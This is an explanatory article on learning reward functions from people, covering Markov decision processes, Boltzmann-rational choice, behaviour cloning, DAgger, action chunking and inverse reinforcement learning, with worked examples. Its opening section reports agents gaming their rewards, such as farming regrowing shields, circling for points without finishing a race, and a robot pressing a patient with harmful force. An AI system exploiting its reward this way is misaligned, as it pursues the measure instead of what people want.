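# Learning reward functions from human demonstration, teaching and instruction

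## The problem of learning a reward from a person

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a machine learns what a person wants from it by watching, questioning or listening to that person. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action with a number according to how good it is for the person. Papers often call the learner a robot, even if it has no body, such as a program that plays a video game.

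In ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer writes the reward function. In reward learning the robot has to infer it from evidence, most often from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions a human took in them. Since the late 1980s researchers have tried having the robot copy the human's actions directly, infer the reward that would explain them, ask questions, learn from instructive examples the human picks, and take instructions in words. All these methods require the robot's designer to assume something about why the human acted as they did. That assumption is easy to overlook when the human is just doing a task, but it matters much more when the human knows that a robot is learning from them and acts with that in mind.

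### Why people cannot simply write the reward down

The standard example is a vacuum cleaner. In a footnote in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that a clever agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The 2010 edition gives the now familiar version in the main text of the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, where the robot cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. This is the best thing the robot can do under the rule its designer wrote.

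The textbook's fix is to reward the clean floor itself, with one point for each clean square at each time step and perhaps a penalty for electricity and noise. This stops the robot from dumping dirt, but a clean floor is harder to measure than the weight of dirt collected. The new reward also doesn't settle how the robot should spread out its work. A robot that does a mediocre job all the time can reach the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. The owner may well care which one they get, but may never have thought about it.

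Trained systems do the same kind of thing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour. In one, which resembles the vacuum robot example, researchers rewarded agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that grow back. The agents learned to leave those units alive, let the shields recover and damage them again. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's score circled a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

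More care does not reliably prevent this. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a creature on a small grid. The creature should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the resulting reward function failed to encode the task for at least some placements of the food and water. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1.0 for being both. The best behaviour under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though the ranking of states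 looks sensible. Most participants had graded how good each state was, but the learner adds up rewards over time. The exact percentage means little because the participants were mostly students working for an hour on a toy problem, but real tasks are rarely this simple.

Language models now also write reward functions, often better ones than people do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model proposes a reward, a robot trains on it and the model revises it. Some of the resulting robots scored well on the benchmark while behaving in ways nobody would want. One robot, meant to scratch a simulated patient's itch, pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two raters judged the behaviour, but a force that large is clearly harmful.

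### States, actions and return

The vacuum robot's behaviour follows from a short calculation that uses the terms of a Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the usual definition. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states s, which are the situations the world can be in; a set of actions a; a transition function T(s, a, s′), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward function R(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state.

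A robot that receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. One can also read γ as the chance, at each step, that the run continues.

On a floor with a single dirty square and γ set to 0.9, a robot that earns one point each time it sucks up dirt gets a return of 1 for cleaning the square and stopping. If it repeatedly cleans the square and dumps the dirt back, its rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. If the robot instead earns one point for every step that ends with the square clean, the dumping cycle still returns about 5.3, but cleaning once and stopping returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

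Designers and learning methods alike usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation or action:

R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₖfₖ(s, a)

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses three features for a robot crossing a room: going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer supplies, so learning the reward means learning the weights. Most rewards that language models write also have this form. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), which also uses weighted sums, identifies redundant terms, exploitable terms and weights that do not match the person's preferences as recurring failures. Learning the weights from a person addresses the last of these most directly. It cannot make up for a missing feature. If a vacuum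 robot's features record only dirt collected and electricity used, no weights will express a preference for a clean floor.

### From behaviour to belief

To learn weights from behaviour, the robot needs a model of how a person with given weights would behave. Perfect choice is too strict a model, since a single slip by the human would rule out the true reward. The usual replacement is the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the person picks one option c, which might be a single action or a whole route. Then

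P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r is the person's reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ they could have picked. Someone who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational: better options get exponentially higher probability, and β sets how reliably. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. Given two options worth 1 and 0, they pick the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and as β grows without limit they never miss. Where actions have later consequences, Q(s, a) takes the place of r(c). It stands for the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

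The formula depends only on the product of β and r, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. A robot therefore has to assume a value for β or for the scale of the reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns language models trained on people's comparisons of the models' outputs, still describes the Boltzmann rule as the standard model of human choice, with β normally fixed.

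The arguments for the rule are reasonable but indirect. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the distribution that assumes the least about a person who, on average, chooses an option within some margin of the best. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from axioms, mainly that the relative probability of two options should not depend on which other options are available. Pitis intends the derivation as advice on how an artificial agent should choose, so it is not evidence about people. The main axiom also fails when some of the options are near-duplicates of each other.

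The robot can then turn the rule around. Its belief, b(r), is the probability it assigns to each candidate reward function r. After it sees the human choose c, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(r) = P(c | r) b(r) / Σ P(c | r′) b(r′)

A person's choice raises the probability of the candidate reward functions that made it likely and lowers that of the others. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) uses a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour is either safe or dangerous. That makes eight candidate reward functions, and an observer who doesn't know which colours are safe starts with a probability of 1/8 on each.

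A robot that must act while it is still unsure of the reward faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the state. After each action it receives an observation, whose probability depends on the action and the state that followed, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief over the possible states. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a corridor has four squares, one of which is the goal and three of which look the same. The agent starts with a belief of 1/3 on each of the three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not find the goal. Its belief shifts to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. That belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to what it should do next. A POMDP does not separate actions that gather information from other actions. Stopping to ask a question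 takes time and gives the agent information, and so does walking into a dead end. In reward learning, the reward function is the hidden part of the state and the human's actions serve as observations. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built this view into a game between human and robot.

### Grass and pavement

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A robot watches a person walk to a goal and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, as walking on pavement always is. Let the robot's prior probability that grass is allowed be 1/2.

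Suppose the walker is a literal human, one who simply pursues the reward and ignores what the robot will infer. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good and the walker takes each half the time. If grass is forbidden, the walker always keeps to the pavement. The robot sees the person on the pavement, and Bayes' rule gives

P(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3

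A robot that interprets actions as if the human were literal is called a literal robot. A second walk on the pavement would lower its belief to 1/5 and a third to 1/9, while a single walk on the grass would raise it to 1.

A pedagogic human picks actions partly for what they tell the robot. If grass is allowed, this walker always takes the grass, because the pavement would leave the robot in doubt. A robot that expects such behaviour reads the pavement quite differently:

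P(allowed | pavement) = (0 × 1/2) / (0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 0

The robot concludes from one walk that grass is forbidden. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) call such a robot pragmatic, by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose particular words. Milli and Dragan call it pedagogic.

The two robots saw the same walk and started from the same prior. They differ only in what they assume about the walker's reasons, and either of them can be wrong:

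| After one walk on the pavement | The human is literal | The human is pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot: belief 1/3 | Correct | Too weak: grass is certainly forbidden |
| Pragmatic robot: belief 0 | Too strong: the chance is still 1/3 | Correct |

Such a mismatch between the robot's model of the human and the human's real behaviour is called misspecification. Here it is worse for a pragmatic robot to face a literal human than for a literal robot to face a pedagogic one. The literal robot stays uncertain when it could have been sure, but seeing more walks will reduce its uncertainty. If grass is allowed and the walker is literal, the pragmatic robot has an even chance of becoming certain of something false. It cannot then recover by Bayes' rule, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this result, which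 favours assuming that the human is literal.

The certainty comes partly from the round numbers. In the model of Ho and colleagues, a teacher chooses each demonstration with probability proportional to how strongly a literal observer would believe the truth after seeing it, raised to a power α. When grass is allowed, walking on it would give the observer a belief of 1 that it is allowed, and walking on the pavement would give a belief of 1/3. At α = 1 the teacher therefore takes the grass three times in four, and a robot that accounts for this has a belief of 1/5 that grass is allowed after seeing the teacher take the pavement. The teacher always takes the grass, and the robot's belief falls to zero, only in the limit as α goes to infinity.

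The literal robot's 1/3 is just as sensitive. If forbidden grass carries a finite penalty, a Boltzmann-rational walker will sometimes stray onto it. When β times the penalty is 2, the walker does so 12% of the time, and the robot's belief that grass is allowed is 0.36 after a pavement walk. If the robot's designer instead counts two routes across the lawn rather than one, all as good as the pavement when grass is allowed, the Boltzmann rule gives the pavement a probability of only 1/3 in that case. The belief then drops from 1/3 to 1/4, although the walker hasn't changed. Pitis describes this problem with near-duplicates.

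People do not fit fully into either category. Ho and colleagues found that participants asked to show a task took different routes from those who simply did it. Fisac and colleagues expect people to teach even without being asked, because a robot that understands the goal is a better helper. A person who knew that the robot interpreted their actions as teaching could adjust to that too. The robot could then adjust in turn, and this process has no obvious stopping point.

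Pedagogic behaviour is one form of strategic behaviour, which someone chooses for its effect on what another party believes or does. A pedagogic human wants the robot to get the answer right, but not all strategic humans do. For example, a walker who is allowed on the grass but would rather keep the robot off it might stay on the pavement whenever the robot is watching. The literal robot's belief that grass is allowed then falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 over three walks, while the pragmatic robot is certain after the first walk that it is forbidden. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but their models assume that nobody stays on the pavement to keep a robot off the grass.

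## Copying the human's actions, from the late 1980s

A robot can skip the question of why the human acted and just copy what they did. This is imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. The designer cuts each demonstration into pairs (s, a), a situation and the action the human took in it, and trains a policy to predict the action from the situation, much as one trains a program to name the animal in a photograph. Training usually looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximising

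Σ log π(a | s)

over all the pairs. The formula contains no reward function, no β and no belief about what the human wants.

### A van that learned to steer

The best-known early case is a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which Pomerleau trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct turn. It drove the van 400 metres through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver. The driver took the van along a road at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes, while the network learned to match 30-by-32-pixel camera images to the driver's steering. The network could then drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including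 on parts of the road it had not seen.

Good driving was incomplete training material because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road and so never demonstrates how to get back there. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted each image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, which produced 14 extra views of a van in the wrong place, and adjusted the steering direction for each one. Pomerleau calculated these extra labels, rather than recording them from the driver, by assuming that a driver who had drifted would want to return to the centre. He therefore added a little knowledge of the driver's goal by hand.

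### Why small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put the problem into a formula. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost at most 1, and let ε be the probability that the cloned policy departs from the human's action in situations that the human visits. The robot starts where the human starts, so its chance of making its first mistake at any particular step is at most about ε. After that mistake it may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, and ε says nothing about how it behaves there. In the worst case it gets everything wrong from then on, so a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1. Adding this up over all the steps gives

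ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the task's length. The published theorem puts the extra cost at no more than T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to examples where it really does grow quadratically.

If a car steers wrongly once in a thousand steps and never gets back on the road afterwards, the probability that it has left the road by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. On average, it spends 4.9 of the first 100 steps off the road and 18.8 of the first 200, nearly four times as many. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

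### Asking about the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed getting the missing examples from the human. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The human performs the task, and the robot trains a first policy on the recorded pairs.
2. The robot runs its current policy and records the situations it gets into.
3. The human labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
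4. The robot adds the new pairs to all the old ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The robot repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2 the human can also choose some of the actions, less often with each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the collection with situations that a better policy would never reach.

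The calculation changes because ε now measures errors in the situations that the robot itself gets into. If the robot controls the first t steps and the human the rest, and the robot is then given one more step, it departs from the human's choice there with probability ε. If one such departure adds the equivalent of at most u bad steps when the human takes over straight afterwards, then handing over all T steps this way adds at most uTε, plus a constant that comes from the training procedure. If the car needs the equivalent of five bad steps to recover and ε is still 0.001, the main term is 0.5 over 100 steps and 1.0 over 200.

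However, a policy that has to cope with its own mistakes faces a wider range of situations, so its ε may be higher. And if even the human couldn't recover from a mistake, as when the car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, which brings back the factor of T².

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the kart can fall off a floating track, Ross and colleagues found that cloning a human player did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner never got into.

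### Who decides when the human takes over

DAgger needs an expert who is available in every round. The expert also has the odd task of saying what they would do while the robot does something else, which is difficult and uncomfortable with a real car.

Later methods let the human take control. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the general loop, in which a rule chooses at each step between the human's action and the robot's. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the human makes this choice. They watch the robot, take the controls when they see trouble and hand them back afterwards, and their actions in between become training data. Other methods have the robot decide. *DADAgger* (2023), for example, uses disagreement between several versions of the policy to choose which situations to put to the expert. This saves the expert's time, but versions trained on the same demonstrations can have the same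 weaknesses and agree on the wrong action.

When the human chooses when to take over, the timing carries information that HG-DAgger does not use. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its next move being harmless and to it lowering the person's reward by 3, and the effort of stepping in lowers that reward by 1. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they step in 88% of the time when the move is bad and 27% of the time when it is harmless. The robot should then assign a 77% probability that its move was bad if the person takes over, and 14% if they do nothing. Leaving the robot alone is therefore also evidence, provided the person was paying attention.

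These figures depend on how much effort stepping in is assumed to take. For someone who doesn't mind stepping in at all, a takeover should raise the chance only to 66%. The figures also rest on the assumption that the person steps in only to avoid a loss. Someone who wants the robot to learn might deliberately let it drift towards the kerb to show it the way back. A robot that took the delay as approval would learn that drifting is fine. HG-DAgger avoids this error because it copies only the recovery.

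### What newer theory changes

The quadratic bound takes ε as given, but ε depends on the amount of data. Longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps, so if the same policy applies at every step, ε can shrink roughly as 1/T for a fixed number of demonstrations. This cancels one of the bound's two factors of T. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) reviews a stronger result from 2024. For a deterministic expert and sparse rewards, the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with the logarithmic formula above does not depend on the task's length. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can do better in the worst case, so DAgger's advantage must come from favourable conditions, such as mistakes that the expert can easily undo.

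Copying is harder still when actions are continuous, like steering angles and joint positions, because a program can only approximate them, whereas it can match a discrete move exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the gap between execution error and training error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert acts smoothly and the physical system damps disturbances without any control. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and demonstrations that do not reveal which system the robot is in. Either expert's way of correcting errors would destabilise the other's system. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate neither expert, and any smooth, deterministic policy that does imitate them makes small errors grow in one of the two.

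Some methods avoid the theorem's result, and robotics laboratories were already using one of them, action chunking. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries out several before taking another observation. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that chunking prevents the exponential growth in error if the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. Where it does not, they add random noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations, so that the data include the expert's corrections. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, this teaches the policy to recover from errors, but it uses real corrections, and nobody has to label the robot's own runs.

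Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested how often real tasks meet the stability condition by injecting small errors into policies on twelve manipulation tasks and measuring whether the errors grew. Few states clearly damped the errors. Errors often grew in the states where the measurement was conclusive, and letting the policy look again seldom made them shrink instead. Because damping was so rare, some of chunking's success must come from something other than stability.

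### Pauses and other things the robot cannot see

Part of the explanation is how people give demonstrations. A cloned policy normally chooses its action from the current camera image, or the last two, as if the human had done the same. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes demonstrations of opening a drawer in which the person reached the handle, stopped for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image learns to wait with some probability and otherwise pull. A chunked policy can learn the whole pause, but it doesn't learn to check the grip, which may have been why the person paused.

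On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured a success rate of 69% for policies that chose one action at a time from the current image and 89% for chunked policies, which chose several actions at once. Policies that chose each action from an older image reached 94%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the success rate was 28% for the one-step policy, 75% for the chunked policy and 52% for the policy that used an older image.

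Researchers disagree about how much human memory matters here. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, compared demonstrators that acted only on the current situation with ones that also used the past. When demonstrators used only the current situation, the best policies generally observed again after every action. On a furniture-assembly task, this change of demonstrator mattered much more than attempts to reduce compounding error, including HG-DAgger. Lazzati and colleagues found little relation, across tasks, between how much the demonstrator relied on the past and how much chunking helped. Zeng and colleagues changed the demonstrator directly, which tests causation better, but they used at least 200 demonstrations per task, while Lazzati and colleagues used 50. With less data, the policy makes more errors, so compounding probably matters more.

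### Robot manipulation in 2025 and 2026

According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large robot-policy project since 2023 has used chunking. These projects clone on a large scale, but their policies still perform well below the demonstrators. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge supplied 200 demonstrations for each of 100 simulated household tasks, about 1,950 hours recorded by people operating the robot remotely. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, trained a single policy on these demonstrations and came ninth. The policy's average score was 0.39, where a task's score is the share of its goal conditions met and a finished task scores 1.

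On 14 of the tasks, the team gave control of the robot to an agent built on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. The agent moved the robot through software tools and had practised on training versions of the tasks. It averaged 0.64 on these 14 tasks, compared with 0.11 for the cloned policy. The team picked them because the agent had already done better on them in trials, so the gap can't be generalised to the other 86. The result still shows that a cloned policy can perform very poorly on a task after training on 200 successful demonstrations of it.

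The quality of demonstrations matters as well as their number, and whether a demonstration completes the task is a poor measure of its quality. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) scripted demonstrations of grasping and of inserting a peg, all of which completed the task. Some sets of 30 demonstrations kept the path, the angle of contact and the timing consistent, while others varied one of the three. Policies trained on the varied sets had success rates 70 percentage points lower on average. The study used one kind of policy and small data sets, and policies trained on larger sets might tolerate more variety. Sun and colleagues also found that novices can learn to give consistent demonstrations.

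This is compatible with the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that cloning avoids runaway errors when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, because the two findings concern different kinds of variety. Noise pushes the arm into new positions while the expert keeps following the same policy, so each position still has one correct action. A demonstrator who grasps a cup from the left one day and from the right the next shows two different actions for the same position. A small data set for cloning should therefore have varied situations and consistent responses to them.

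### Copying without knowing the purpose

Behaviour cloning treats the human as a source of correct labels. It assumes that each recorded action was a good one for the situation the robot sees, and that the human would have done the same with no robot watching. Since the robot forms no belief about the reward, a human who acts to influence it can't give it a false one. If someone stays off the grass only to keep the robot off, the robot learns to stay off. But the robot also copies whatever people do to make themselves clear, such as the altered routes in Ho and colleagues' experiment, and would keep taking those detours when there was no longer anyone to explain anything to.

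Without a reward function, the robot also has little basis for deciding what to do when circumstances change. Pomerleau reported that at a fork in the road the network could favour both branches and swing between them. A human driver chooses a branch based on their destination, which the training pairs did not record. Pomerleau also trained separate networks for a dirt road, a cycle path and a highway. Larchenko and colleagues needed only one policy for 100 tasks, but it still relied on demonstrations of every task.

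Copying also gives the robot no way to look for something better than what the human did. The bounds above all measure how far the robot falls short of the demonstrator. It can improve a little on a careless demonstrator. If a person picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, a robot that always takes the more frequent action will pick the better one every time. But it can't correct a mistake that the person makes consistently, because that mistake looks the same in the data as a correct action. Some people also know what good performance looks like but cannot produce it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sports coach, whose advice helps athletes do things that the coach cannot do. A robot that learned only by cloning the coach's attempts would never do better than those attempts.

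## Inferring the reward behind an expert's behaviour, from 2000

A robot that knew where the driver wanted to go would not swing between the two branches of a fork. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer such goals by looking for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. The robot can then use it to plan for itself, even in situations no demonstration covers.

### What the behaviour requires of the reward

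Ng and Russell framed the problem as a Markov decision process in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In the simplest version, the robot knows the transition function, the discount factor and the human's entire policy, and assumes that no other policy would do better. The reward R depends only on the state, so it is a list with one number per state.

Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the human acts as observed, and let Pₐ be the same table for a human who takes action a instead. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, so V = R + γPV, which gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average. As Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this means that PV must be at least as large as PₐV in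 every state. Putting the two together gives

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Suppose a person can move between a kitchen and a hall, and always goes to the kitchen and stays there. The condition then reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 1,000 and −1,000. Any reward that is the same in every state, such as 0 and 0, also satisfies it, because every policy is then optimal, including the one the person followed.

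Ng and Russell therefore added a preference among the rewards that fit. Their rule favours rewards with a high score, which is the margin by which the human's action beats the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. The rule also needs a cap on how large a reward can be. In the two-room example with γ = 0.9, it gives the kitchen the highest allowed reward and the hall the lowest if λ is below 1.8, and gives both zero if λ is above 1.8. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the designer's choice of λ.

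### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as the human without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

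μ(π) = E[f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + …]

Since the reward is w·f(s), the policy's expected return is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations are only close, at a distance of at most ε from the human's, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(human)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(human)‖ ≤ ε

because the length of w is at most 1. The robot can estimate μ(human) by averaging over demonstrations. It then searches for a policy that comes close:

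1. The robot starts with any policy and computes its feature expectations.
2. It finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the human outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, it stops.
4. Otherwise it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds this policy to its list and returns to step 2.

Step 2 produces a guess at the reward the human was pursuing. At the end, the designer can look through the list and choose a policy. Alternatively, the robot can mix the policies by picking one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average close to μ(human).

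For example, a person drives to work by one of three roads. The features are minutes of fast driving and minutes of quiet driving, and the trip is short enough to ignore discounting. The motorway has 8 fast minutes and 2 quiet ones, the country lanes have 2 and 8, and the road through town has 2 and 2. Over ten trips, the person takes the motorway six times, the lanes three times and the town road once, so the trips average 5.6 fast minutes and 3.8 quiet ones.

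The robot starts with the town road. The person averages 3.6 more fast minutes and 1.8 more quiet minutes than this route provides, so the weights that best separate the two are in the proportion 2 for fast to 1 for quiet. With weights of 2 and 1, the motorway scores 18, the lanes 12 and the town road 6, so the robot adds the motorway to its list. A mixture of the town road and the motorway can match the person's 5.6 fast minutes but has only 2 quiet ones. The next weights are therefore 0 for fast and 1 for quiet, and the robot adds the lanes. A mixture of 60% motorway, 30% lanes and 10% town road now matches both averages exactly, so the margin is zero and the search ends.

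If the person's true weights are 0.2 for fast and 0.8 for quiet, the person and the robot both average 4.16 per trip. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, both average 5.06, but taking the motorway every day would earn 6.2. The mixture reproduces the person's lapses along with their preferences, whereas a designer who looked through the list could pick the motorway.

### The guarantee and the experiments

Abbeel and Ng proved that the search ends after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, k, and to 1/((1 − γ)ε)². They also proved that the robot comes within ε of the human's return, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations is at least

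2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 100,000 demonstrations to get within a tenth of the largest possible return. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the loss grows in proportion to the largest approximation error.

In practice the method needed far less. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time. The robot came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's action in squares it had seen, and acted randomly elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. However, the test suited the method, because the expert was a program that acted optimally, the reward really was a weighted sum of the features, and the robot knew the transition function. The score also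 came from the best policy on the robot's list, which nobody could identify with certainty without knowing the true reward.

In the driving experiment, a simulated car travelled along a highway faster than all the other traffic. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that avoided collisions and one, called "nasty", that hit as many cars as possible. The robot reproduced each style well enough for an observer to recognise it. In the nasty style, the person's rate on the collision feature was 0.117 and the robot's was 0.133, and the learned weight on collisions was positive.

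The learned weights are a less reliable guide to what the driver wanted. In one style, the driver stayed off the road on the right and returned only to hit cars in the right lane. The driver was off the road 71% of the time, but the learned weight for being in the right lane was slightly higher than the weight for being off the road. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covered performance but not the weights.

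### Experts who make mistakes

Feature matching tolerates an imperfect human but doesn't identify which of their actions were mistakes. Two later methods model the human's errors with the Boltzmann rule, but they apply it to different things.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to single actions. The probability that the human takes action a in state s is proportional to

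exp(β Q*(s, a, R))

where Q* is the best return the human can expect from taking a if the reward is R. The robot multiplies these probabilities over all the recorded actions and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

Modelling the person as Boltzmann-rational lets the robot find evidence against the zero reward. If nothing had any value, the person would choose between the two options at random, and the chance of going to the kitchen ten times out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. If the kitchen's reward is higher by 3 and β = 1, the chance is 62%. A robot that gave these two rewards equal priors would now favour the second by about 630 to 1. If the robot knows β, a noisy expert's errors also show how much worse the alternatives are, whereas a perfect expert's actions show only which action is best.

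Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to picking the single most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero. They argued that this reward can be unrepresentative when several quite different rewards fit. To act, the robot should average the reward functions, weighted by its belief in each, and plan for the average. A fixed policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy that is best for the average reward also has the highest expected return. This holds only if the robot will learn nothing more before it finishes, since a robot that could ask a question first might do better.

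In tests on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's. The demonstrators were imperfect simulated experts, not people. They either had not quite learned the best policy or planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the rule to whole paths. Many different mixtures of paths match the same feature totals, and they chose the one with maximum entropy, which is the one that adds no preference beyond what the totals require. Where actions have certain outcomes, this gives each path ζ the probability

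P(ζ | w) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Σ exp(w·f(ζ′))

where f(ζ) is the path's feature total and the sum runs over all paths. The robot adjusts w to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The direction of each adjustment is the human's average feature totals minus those the model predicts, so the two match when the adjusting stops, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over.

In the commuting example, the model has to give the three roads probabilities in the ratio 6:3:1. The motorway has six more fast minutes than the town road, so exp(6w₁) = 6 and w₁ = 0.30. The lanes have six more quiet minutes than the town road, so exp(6w₂) = 3 and w₂ = 0.18. A robot that plans with these weights takes the motorway every time and treats the other four trips as errors. This is wrong if the person took the lanes on days with a carsick passenger, because neither feature records who is in the car.

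The rule can give very different probabilities when applied to paths than when applied to actions. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, a driver has three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. On the way back, the driver meets the junctions in a different order, and the action model's probabilities change even though the driver likes all three routes equally. A robot that uses the action model to infer rewards can therefore mistake the layout of the junctions for a preference.

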